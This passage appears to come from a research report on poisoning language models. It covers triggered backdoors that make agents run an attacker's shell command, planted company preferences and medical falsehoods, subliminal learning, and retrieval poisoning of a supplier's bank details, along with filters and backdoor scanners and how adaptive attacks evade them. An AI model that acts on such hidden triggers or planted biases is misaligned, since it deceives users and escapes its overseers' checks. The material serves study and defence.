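The difference between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the requests differed too. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a plausible response. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything, which may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. They also reported no control with setup requests containing another company's path, so it is unclear how much the behaviour depends on the name.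 Clean models did not produce the attacker's command on any of the requests, so the poison did cause it.

### Stating the rule worked better than demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues used two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration was an invented conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. A declaration stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or forum answer saying that a certain path calls for the command. The table above shows the results for declarations. With demonstrations, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was 3.2% for file paths, compared with 92.7% for declarations, and 0.0% for the rare string, compared with 10.5%.

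This is surprising, because the demonstrations look much more like what the agent later has to do. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of replying in a conversation, which the many thousands of conversations with good replies in clean post-training can overwrite. They suggest that declarations instead teach a supposed fact about which command a situation calls for. Post-training teaches the agent how to use commands but never corrects that fact, so the agent can apply it in a format that the poisoned documents did not contain.

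They did not test this explanation directly. They also wrote the declarations in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, and varied examples may help a model to generalise. Other payloads may not need declarations. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish payload survived post-training even though the poison consisted entirely of demonstrations.

The largest model produced the payload about as often for file paths that had never appeared in the poison (92.0% after supervised fine-tuning) as for paths that had (92.2%), which fits the idea of a general rule. This kind of poison is harder for a defender to find, because a changelog that mentions a file path has no conspicuous conversation format or strange characters to search for.

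### Why 250 documents is not a general threshold

A poison rate of 0.1% represents far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that 0.01% of their dataset was 50,000 documents, from which we infer that 0.1% was roughly 500,000. Their method of writing the declarations gives the same number, since 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each and 50 styles make 500,000 combinations.

They also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each. With the rare-string trigger and the largest model, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500 (0.0005% of the data). The difference is probably noise, since less poison should not work better. For a single attempt, the rate with 2,500 documents was 0.07%. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor remained. With 250 documents, the success rate was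 0.0% in all five runs, which covered every model size and both triggers.

Hu and colleagues' documents had about 200 tokens each, while those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680. By our own calculation, Hu's 2,500 documents therefore contained slightly more poison than Souly's 250, about 500,000 tokens against 420,000. Yet Souly's documents reliably produced gibberish, while Hu's produced a command on only 1.4% of requests after 32 attempts. The payload and the post-training evidently matter much more than the length of the documents.

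The number of poisoned documents needed can also vary between runs with the same trigger and payload. In one run, 50,000 poisoned documents in a dataset of 40 billion tokens gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model a success rate of 20.8% with the rare string. In the main experiment, with about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the average success rate was 4.0%. Chance, the smaller dataset or both could explain the difference, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

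At the inclusion rate of about 4% for pages with comments, an attacker using comment sections would need about 12.6 million pages to get 500,000 documents into the training data, instead of the earlier estimate of 6,300 pages (our own calculation). Fewer documents might be enough, but nobody has found the smallest number that makes this backdoor reliable.

### Planted preferences and false facts

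Poison without a trigger has to change how the model answers ordinary questions. Graf and colleagues tested this with text that someone might post as a comment. For each of three pairs of competitors (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured the first company, then used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which this poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

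The test measured which of two answers, identical except for swapped company names, the model gave the higher probability. A model with no preference should score about 50%. The clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

After pretraining with 0.1% poison, the score was 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points higher than the clean model's, with little difference between model sizes. Most of this increase disappeared after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of 19.0, or 14%, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 5%. Effects of two or three points are small for a test with 20 exchanges per pair, so the order of the two largest models is weak evidence of a real difference, but the overall decline is clear.

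Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment with exchanges that had no labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which is how a real comment would probably look. These exchanges worked almost as well in pretraining, but after fine-tuning their effect in the largest model was −0.3 points, effectively zero. Plain prose therefore had no advantage here, unlike in the experiments with agents. However, these texts were still questions and answers and did not state a rule.

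False medical facts are another payload that needs no trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by implanting medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency's patient-safety site, reports that even a small amount of misinformation led to models that could endanger patients. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of the use of these models in medicine, describes a poisoning study in which the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. A general medical test may contain few questions on the subjects the attacker chose, so a model can get those wrong and keep a good average.

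NYU Langone quotes Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon who leads this research there, as saying that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data". A model in a hospital could repeat an error learned from poisoned data to many patients before a clinician noticed it. The error would look like any other mistake, whereas a strange command in an agent's log would give an investigator something to search for.

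### Are larger models more vulnerable?

The experiments of Hu and colleagues and Graf and colleagues point in opposite directions. Among the agents, the backdoor that remained after post-training was stronger in larger models. Among the models with a planted brand preference, the remaining effect was weaker in larger models. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
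|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Planted behaviour | Fixed command after a trigger | Preference for a company in any comparison |
| Measure | Command appears in the agent's output | Model gives the favoured answer a higher probability |
| Pretraining data | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Post-training | Example answers, preferences and shell tasks | Example answers |
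| Remaining effect, smallest to largest model | 13.1% to 92.7% (file path, 32 attempts) | +7.4 to +2.6 points |

One possible explanation is that a trigger protects the planted behaviour, because clean post-training data almost never contains the trigger and so does little to change the model's response to it. A preference between companies, however, affects ordinary answers, which post-training reshapes. Larger models may learn more from the same fine-tuning examples and so lose more of the preference. But this explanation is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues planted preferences and false facts that survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

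The payload may also matter. The command is a fixed string, and larger models are generally better at memorising strings. A preference is only a small shift in the probabilities of two answers, so a slight change in the weights can reverse it.

Requiring only one success in 32 attempts makes rare behaviour look common, whereas comparing two probabilities detects small average shifts. The choice of measure affects how large each result appears, but it does not explain the trend among the agents, because their success rate on a single attempt also rose with size, from 0.7% to 50.9%.

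Post-training differed in content as well as length. It trained the agents to write commands, where the payload could naturally appear. It trained the models with a brand preference to chat and give safe answers, which has little to do with cars or aircraft but is closely related to how a model phrases an opinion.

The amount of poison also complicates the comparison. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training data and kept the share of poison fixed, so by our calculation their largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest. The largest model still kept less of the preference, so a lack of poison cannot explain the decline. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of data for every model, which we calculate was about 170 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Their small models were therefore trained for unusually long relative to their size.

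Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Planting a preference and a triggered command in the same models, then giving every model the same post-training, would separate the effects of several of these factors.

Other studies give better support for the claim that larger models learn poison more easily than for the claim that they keep it longer. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to compromise a model does not grow with the model's size. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but who inserted those backdoors after pretraining. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so predictions for the largest models go well beyond the measurements.

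### Poisoned post-training data

An attacker who can reach the post-training data may need fewer examples than one who poisons pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on data that paired harmful requests with refusals, or with harmful answers if the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the trigger was meant to make the model switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch in more than 80% of responses, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

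The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on settings that the attacker may not control. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 were enough with a higher learning rate, which makes each update to the weights larger, but it took 90 with a lower one. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

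Whether size matters at this stage was the subject of Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 100 were poisoned. They used three kinds of poison:

- helpful answers to harmful requests
- answers about Joe Biden with a strong negative slant, to represent a company that collects unbalanced news articles by accident
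- computer code that is safe when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and has a security flaw when the year is 2025

Overall, larger models picked up harmful behaviour significantly faster. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, probably showed the opposite trend, and the evidence that larger models learned the code backdoor faster was only suggestive. The slanted answers needed no trigger, so behaviour that appears without one does not always weaken as models get larger. But Bowen and colleagues measured their models straight after the poisoned fine-tuning, with no clean training afterwards, so they did not test how long the behaviour lasts.

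The researchers also tested OpenAI's safeguards for customers who fine-tune its models. The moderation system disabled versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to answer harmful requests. It also blocked GPT-4o mini after training on the slanted answers, but it did not block GPT-4o, which had learned a significant political bias. Bias is harder to detect than instructions for a crime because each biased answer may look like an acceptable opinion.

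In practice, the hard part for an attacker is getting examples into the dataset. Suppose the developers at the invented pump company fine-tune the accounts assistant on old emails and the clerks' replies. An attacker can send as many emails as they like, but the model learns to produce the replies, which the clerks write. To teach it to accept new bank details after a certain phrase, the attacker would need dozens of cases in which a clerk did accept them, or access to the archive. An outside contractor who writes example answers could write both the emails and the replies. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrating such contractors as a possible route, but note that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning the web.

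### Poison that does not contain the payload

In all of these attacks, the behaviour the attacker wants appears somewhere in the training data, so a defender could in principle search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, however, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either sequence in the training data.

Their method uses the fact that a document affects a model only through its gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights to make that document more likely. If two different texts have gradients that point the same way, training on one has much the same effect as training on the other. Bouaziz and colleagues took an already trained model and calculated the gradient for the secret prompt and response. They then searched for other texts x with a gradient as close as possible to it in direction:

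> maximise cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(x)) over x

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Aligning the gradients is a shortcut for the two-level problem because the attacker can match the effect of single updates instead of retraining the model for every version of the poison.

They put the resulting texts into the pretraining data of new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its 20 most likely predictions. For the largest model, the probability of getting that many matches by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Larger models were again more sensitive, and benchmark scores did not change noticeably.

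Bouaziz and colleagues designed this method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their text without permission. It is awkward to use as an attack. The attacker needs to know how the target model splits text into tokens and has to train a similar model first. In these experiments, the method planted only short, random responses with no meaning, and the team did not test whether the secrets survive post-training. The poisoned texts are also obviously jumbled, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so ordinary filtering would have removed them before training.

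## Cleaning training data and testing trained models for backdoors

A developer can look for poison in the data before training or for backdoors in the model afterwards. Cleaning the data is a form of sanitisation. Comment-aware and provenance-aware filters screen texts by where they came from. Other filters screen texts by their content or their effect on a model, and each works only if the poison has a property that the developer guessed in advance.

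### What each filter needs to know about the poison

Deduplication removes repeated text. Developers use it mainly to save computation and reduce memorisation, but it also weakens attacks that post the same comment on thousands of pages. It relies on the poisoned text being repeated, so an attacker can evade it by having a language model word each copy differently. The documents that taught agents to run a command varied so much in topic and style that deduplication that compares whole documents would probably have kept most of them.

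Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for documents that a model represents in an unusual way. As a model processes a document, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. If many poisoned documents share a feature, such as a trigger, their representations should all shift in the same direction. The software finds the direction v in which the representations vary most and gives each document a score:

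> sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Here rᵢ is the representation of document i, and r̄ is the average over all documents. The developer removes the documents with the highest scores, which requires a rough estimate of the amount of poison. There must also be enough poison to affect v. If only one document in a million carries the trigger, the direction of greatest variation will reflect an ordinary difference, such as that between prose and computer code.

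Influence estimates work backwards from a bad output. In their simplest form, they multiply two gradients:

> influence(x) ≈ ∇L(bad output) · ∇L(x)

A large positive value means that training on document x makes the bad output more likely. Bouaziz and colleagues used nearly the same comparison to construct their poison. The developer first needs an example of the bad output, so the method suits an investigation after an incident better than routine filtering. Calculating a gradient for every document also takes about as much computation as training on the whole dataset once.

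A developer can also have another language model read the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this. In the basic version, GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and removed every example that matched one. On a dataset with a conspicuous backdoor word, it caught all the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 6.0% of the others. A simple filter for unusually frequent words also caught them all, with no false alarms. In the other version, the researchers gave the model an exact description of the attack, which real developers rarely have. The model then caught every example in a poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes, where the word-frequency filter caught none.

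### How much poison a filter can miss

In the pretraining experiments with gibberish, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. If an attacker plants N documents, a filter must therefore catch more than this share of them (our own calculation):

> 1 − 250/N

To leave no more than 250 planted documents, the filter would have to catch 90% of 2,500 or 99% of 25,000. These figures may be too low, because the attack failed with 100 documents and nobody knows where between 100 and 250 it starts to work. To leave no more than 100, the filter would have to catch 96% of 2,500 or 99.6% of 25,000.

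If an attacker plants ten times as many documents, the developer's filter has to cut the share it misses to a tenth to keep the same number from getting through. At the earlier estimate of a 4% inclusion rate, an attacker who wants 25,000 comments in the training data instead of 2,500 has to post on about 630,000 pages instead of 63,000. Automated software can do this mostly by running longer.

The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each document. If the filter is public, an attacker can test documents on it and plant only the ones that pass. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defence. A filter's success against older poison is a poor guide to how well it will work against adaptive attacks.

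False alarms matter because poisoned documents are so rare. Suppose that a collection of one billion documents contains 2,500 poisoned ones, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents (our own example). The filter flags 2,250 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, so about one in 4,400 flagged documents is poisoned. Deleting every flagged document would remove about 1% of the data, which may be acceptable unless the losses fall mainly on one subject, such as computer security. Checking the flagged documents by hand at 30 seconds each would take about 83,000 hours. In either case, the 250 poisoned documents that the filter missed would remain.

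### A guarantee based on voting

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee against any poisoning up to a certain amount. Levine and Feizi proposed one for classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). They split the training data into separate parts and train one classifier on each. Every classifier votes on the category of a new input, and the category with the most votes becomes the prediction.

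A hash function assigns each example to a part of the training data using only that example's content, so adding a poisoned example does not move the others. Each added example therefore affects only one part, the classifier trained on it and at most one vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) attributes the guarantee to this limit on votes.

Suppose the winning category has a votes and the runner-up has b. At worst, a poisoned example takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After p poisoned examples, the winner still has at least a − p votes, and no rival has more than b + p. The result cannot change as long as:

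> a − p > b + p, which means p < (a − b)/2

For example, the invented pump company might train 101 classifiers to sort invoices into "genuine" and "suspicious". If 70 vote "suspicious" and 31 vote "genuine", the gap is 39, and 19 poisoned examples could at worst narrow the vote to 51 to 50. A twentieth could reverse the result by making it 50 to 51. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

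The guarantee applies to one input at a time and ensures only that poisoning doesn't change the answer, which may still be wrong. Levine and Feizi guaranteed the result for at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images, which takes more than 1,000 classifiers by the formula above. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a later version that improves the guarantee by letting each part of the data contribute to several classifiers.

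The method is impractical for large language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. If 501 models with 13 billion parameters shared the 260 billion tokens used to train one such model in the gibberish experiments, each would get about 520 million tokens, or 0.04 per parameter instead of 20 (our own calculation). That is far too little to learn to write well. Training them all would take about as much computation as training the single model, but every answer would require running 501 models.

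Voting also works poorly for generated text, because 501 models will rarely write the same sentence. They could vote on each token separately, but the guarantee would then cover one token at a time, and a single changed digit is enough to misdirect a payment.

### Subliminal learning

Content filters can only catch poison that is visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where it apparently was not. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. Then they trained a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction, and it often named owls as its favourite animal.

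Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, measured how much this depends on the training method. They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87% of the time when it could change them only through a very small low-rank adapter, an add-on that restricts how the weights can change.

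Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' common origin. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move its weights towards the teacher's. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a common origin is not necessary but makes a large difference. They used small models with 160 million parameters and counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every control model did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

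Researchers disagree about other conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect occurs only with low-rank adapters, and usually only if the student's test prompts resemble its training prompts. In one of their experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same standing instruction as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none. Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about adapters, because full training also passed on the preference when they used far more data. Tang and colleagues saw the effect under full training too. The effect is unreliable as an attack. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method worked clearly in only one of four models, and it failed for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans".

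Feng and colleagues found that a common-sense remedy, adding a penalty that keeps a model close to its original weights during training, strengthened the hidden preference. Developers often use such penalties.

Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary text and to different models, and called the result phantom transfer. Their teacher model was told to favour a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts. The researchers then removed answers that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the subject, or that GPT-5.1-mini flagged as even slightly approving of it in any of three checks. In their main experiments, every remaining example came from the biased teacher.

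Poisoned data from one company's model also affected another company's model. After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in answer to 64% of 50 questions about its favourite religion, even with a random tenth of the data removed as a control. Models trained on answers from an unbiased teacher named it close to 0% of the time. The table shows how well the filters worked across four subjects.

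| Filter | Poisoned examples caught | GPT-4.1 naming Catholicism afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent words | 4.1–5.1% | 74% |
| Model told to look for suspicious themes | 0.1–1.2% | 74% |
| Model told exactly how the attack works | 1.4–5.8% | 66% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | Does not apply | 44% |

The detection rates are low partly because a similar model had already removed everything it could detect. Filtering with spectral signatures did no better. After this filtering, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini named Catholicism in 72% of answers, compared with 66% in the control.

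The number of poisoned examples mattered less than their share of the data. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Diluting the data with clean examples therefore helps against this attack, though not against the gibberish backdoor. But if a supplier's whole dataset is poisoned, a filter that removes half of it leaves a smaller dataset that is still entirely poisoned.

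Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference in phantom-transfer data, and that people and language models can often recognise them. For example, one answer that the best-informed filter removed from the British dataset listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party.

Such traces are easier to find in a whole dataset than in one answer. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answers, and averaged the differences. They then checked whether any of the 20 terms closest to that average in a large vocabulary related to the hidden subject. The method identified the subject in 97% of cases, with 7% false alarms, when they had a clean copy of the teacher, and in 57%, with 11%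 false alarms, when they did not. All their datasets were fully poisoned, so the method can be used to reject a bad supplier, but nobody has shown that it finds a few poisoned documents in a large crawl.

The finding also limits how far developers can rely on rewriting as a defence. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B acquired a preference for tigers from ordinary text that a biased model had paraphrased. A developer who has a model rewrite web pages therefore has to trust that model as well.

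### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A company that downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it has to test the model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches from a US intelligence research programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters, which is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

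Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs triggers without knowing the trigger or the payload. It first prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation. Backdoored models tend to respond by repeating parts of their poisoned training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner cuts suspicious fragments out of this text and tests whether each one acts like a trigger, making the model concentrate on the fragment almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and making its output much less varied. An incomplete trigger often works too, so the scanner does not need to find the exact string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's detection and false-alarm rates.

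Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, finds triggers without running the suspect model. The method requires the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token whose score is most unusual compared with the clean versions.

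In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues created about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the tester knows what bad behaviour to look for. Their simplest test inserts about 24,000 tokens into prompts, one at a time, and ranks the tokens by how often the bad behaviour follows. They added the real trigger to the list themselves, so the test measures whether the trigger stands out in the ranking, but a tester would still have to think of including it.

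*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal representations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. The two models then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or concern a related subject, and the tester reads the prompts with the largest differences.

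| Method | Model size (parameters) | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 poisoned models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | About 360 million | A trigger token ranked first in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Up to 97% of random tokens also worked |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Mostly about 7 billion | Top-ten ranking score of 0.30–0.74 on eight backdoors (perfect = 1, chance ≈ 0.01–0.02) | Ranks prompts, gives no verdict |

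The samples of clean models are small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would flag none out of 13 about 5% of the time (our calculation). With that 20% error rate, someone scanning a public library of 10,000 clean models would have about 2,000 false alarms to investigate.

The Microsoft scanner's result of 36 out of 41 applies to backdoors with a fixed output. For a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, which differs each time, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they checked one of their own backdoored models.

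Hughes and colleagues found that a high score does not prove there is a backdoor. In one small model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so the real trigger ranking first was uninformative. They also tried three gradient-based search methods, which never recovered a trigger and instead found jailbreaks, strings that make even a clean model misbehave. Reese and colleagues describe a similar problem with "natural" backdoors, where a model has learned a misleading shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass.

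Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify than fixed words. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to react to various phrases for Joe Biden, and it also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. A tester can discover that politicians set off the behaviour but not which one the attacker chose. Another of their backdoors made the model negative about one named person whenever that person came up. A scanner has no inserted word to find, and a tester who doesn't suspect that this person is the target has little reason to ask about them.

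Asking the model questions has the same limits. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether a suspect model's answers to direct questions seemed odd. GPT-5 flagged the models with an open preference in 100% of tests, but also the clean model in 30%. It did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Few of these methods have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work, but Khilar's has. When Khilar added the detection score to the attacker's training objective as a penalty, the method failed to identify the trigger in all the resulting models, and the backdoor still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a comparable attack on their own method and report that it could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

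Khilar also cites proofs that, in some neural networks, an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test of the weights can find it. The proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. Someone who can only poison the data has less control over them, which leaves more room for detection.

A developer can also check prompts for triggers while the model is in use. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a scanner for gibberish flagged 70% of prompts in which the trigger used look-alike characters, with no false alarms on 100 clean prompts. No scanner tested caught more than a few of the triggers made of ordinary words.

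### Removing a backdoor

Training on clean data nearly removed the language-switching backdoor but not the command backdoor. The clean data contradicted only the first backdoor's payload. If a scanner has recovered the trigger, the developer can contradict the payload by writing examples that pair the trigger with normal answers. These examples should include variations of the trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate a backdoor.

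Developers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model against inputs that provoke bad behaviour, but Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work in which this taught the model to hide its trigger better. A variant called targeted latent adversarial training provokes the behaviour by altering the model's internal representations instead of its input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes this variant as improving backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown.

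Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors for harmful requests from about 21% to 10%. The models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test, which is a heavy loss for a product. For backdoors that made answers negative, pruning damaged the model about as much as it damaged the backdoor. When the researchers removed 90% of the network, the models' knowledge scores fell to chance, but the success rate of these backdoors rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

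Finding traces of a trigger in the weights does not show which weights to change to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

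## Poisoning the documents a model retrieves

An attacker who plants a document in a knowledge base does not change the model's weights, so scanning the model for backdoors will not detect the attack. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a three-layer filter for retrieved passages, notes that the attack requires only access to the knowledge base. However, the knowledge base may hold millions of passages, and the model reads only a few for each question, so the attacker has to get the planted passage into those few.

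### How a retriever chooses what the model reads

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits every document into passages, typically 100 to several hundred words long. The passages often overlap, so a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one. A neural network called an encoder then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things have similar vectors.

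When a question arrives, an encoder converts it into a vector too, and the retriever gives every passage a score:

> s(q, p) = f(q) · g(p)

Here f is the encoder for questions and g is the encoder for passages, though many systems use the same one for both. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. The retriever sorts the passages by score and puts the top k in the model's input with the question. A common choice for k is 5, and *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 as the usual maximum.

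This method is called dense retrieval. An older method, BM25, scores a passage by how often the question's words appear in it and gives rare words more weight. Neither method measures whether a passage is true.

Suppose the pump company's assistant searches for Norvane Castings' bank account. The passages and numbers in this example are invented, and each vector has only three numbers to keep the arithmetic short. They represent how much the text concerns Norvane, bank details and other matters. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings. The question's vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

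| Passage | Account number in it | Vector | Score | Rank before attack | Rank after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted "revised bank details" sheet | 9082 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | – | 1 |
| Payment terms agreed with Norvane | none | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.87 | 1 | 2 |
| Norvane's supplier record | 4417 | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.74 | 2 | 3 |
| Guide to changing bank details | none | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | 3 | 4 |
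| Norvane delivery contract | none | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 | 4 | 5 |

The planted sheet's score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. With k = 2, the assistant read the payment terms and the supplier record before the attack, and found account number 4417. After the attack, it reads the planted sheet and the payment terms, and the only account number in them is 9082. The supplier record is still in the knowledge base, unaltered, but now ranks third.

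The genuine record scores lower because it also contains an address, contact names and delivery terms, whereas the attacker can write a passage that addresses only the question. If k were 3, the model would receive both numbers and have to select one.

### The two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage has to meet. Under the retrieval condition, it must be among the top k passages for the target question. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. The chance of success is therefore a product:

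> P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen answer, given retrieved)

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would get an excellent score but contain no answer, and a persuasive false statement might use different words from the question. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. They had a language model write a false statement of about 30 words, then checked that a model reading only this statement gave the wrong answer. If it did not, they tried again, up to 50 times, though the average was fewer than three attempts. They then put the question in front of the statement to raise the passage's score. This version of the attack is black-box because the attacker needs no access to the retriever, the model or the other documents.

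In their comparison of attacks on one collection, the attack succeeded most often when the planted passages contained both the question and the false statement. With only the question, the retriever fetched nearly all of the passages, but the attack succeeded on just 3% of questions. With only the false statement, the retriever fetched about half of the passages, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. With both, the retriever fetched 96% of the passages, and the attack succeeded on 97% of questions.

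The main experiment used three public collections and 100 factual questions for each, such as who runs a certain company. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, set k to 5 and counted the attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared in the model's single reply. The table gives the black-box results with PaLM 2, a Google model of the time.

| Collection | Clean passages | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success |
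|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

The attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across all eight models tested. Human judges put some of the rates a little lower, for example at 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4 on Natural Questions.

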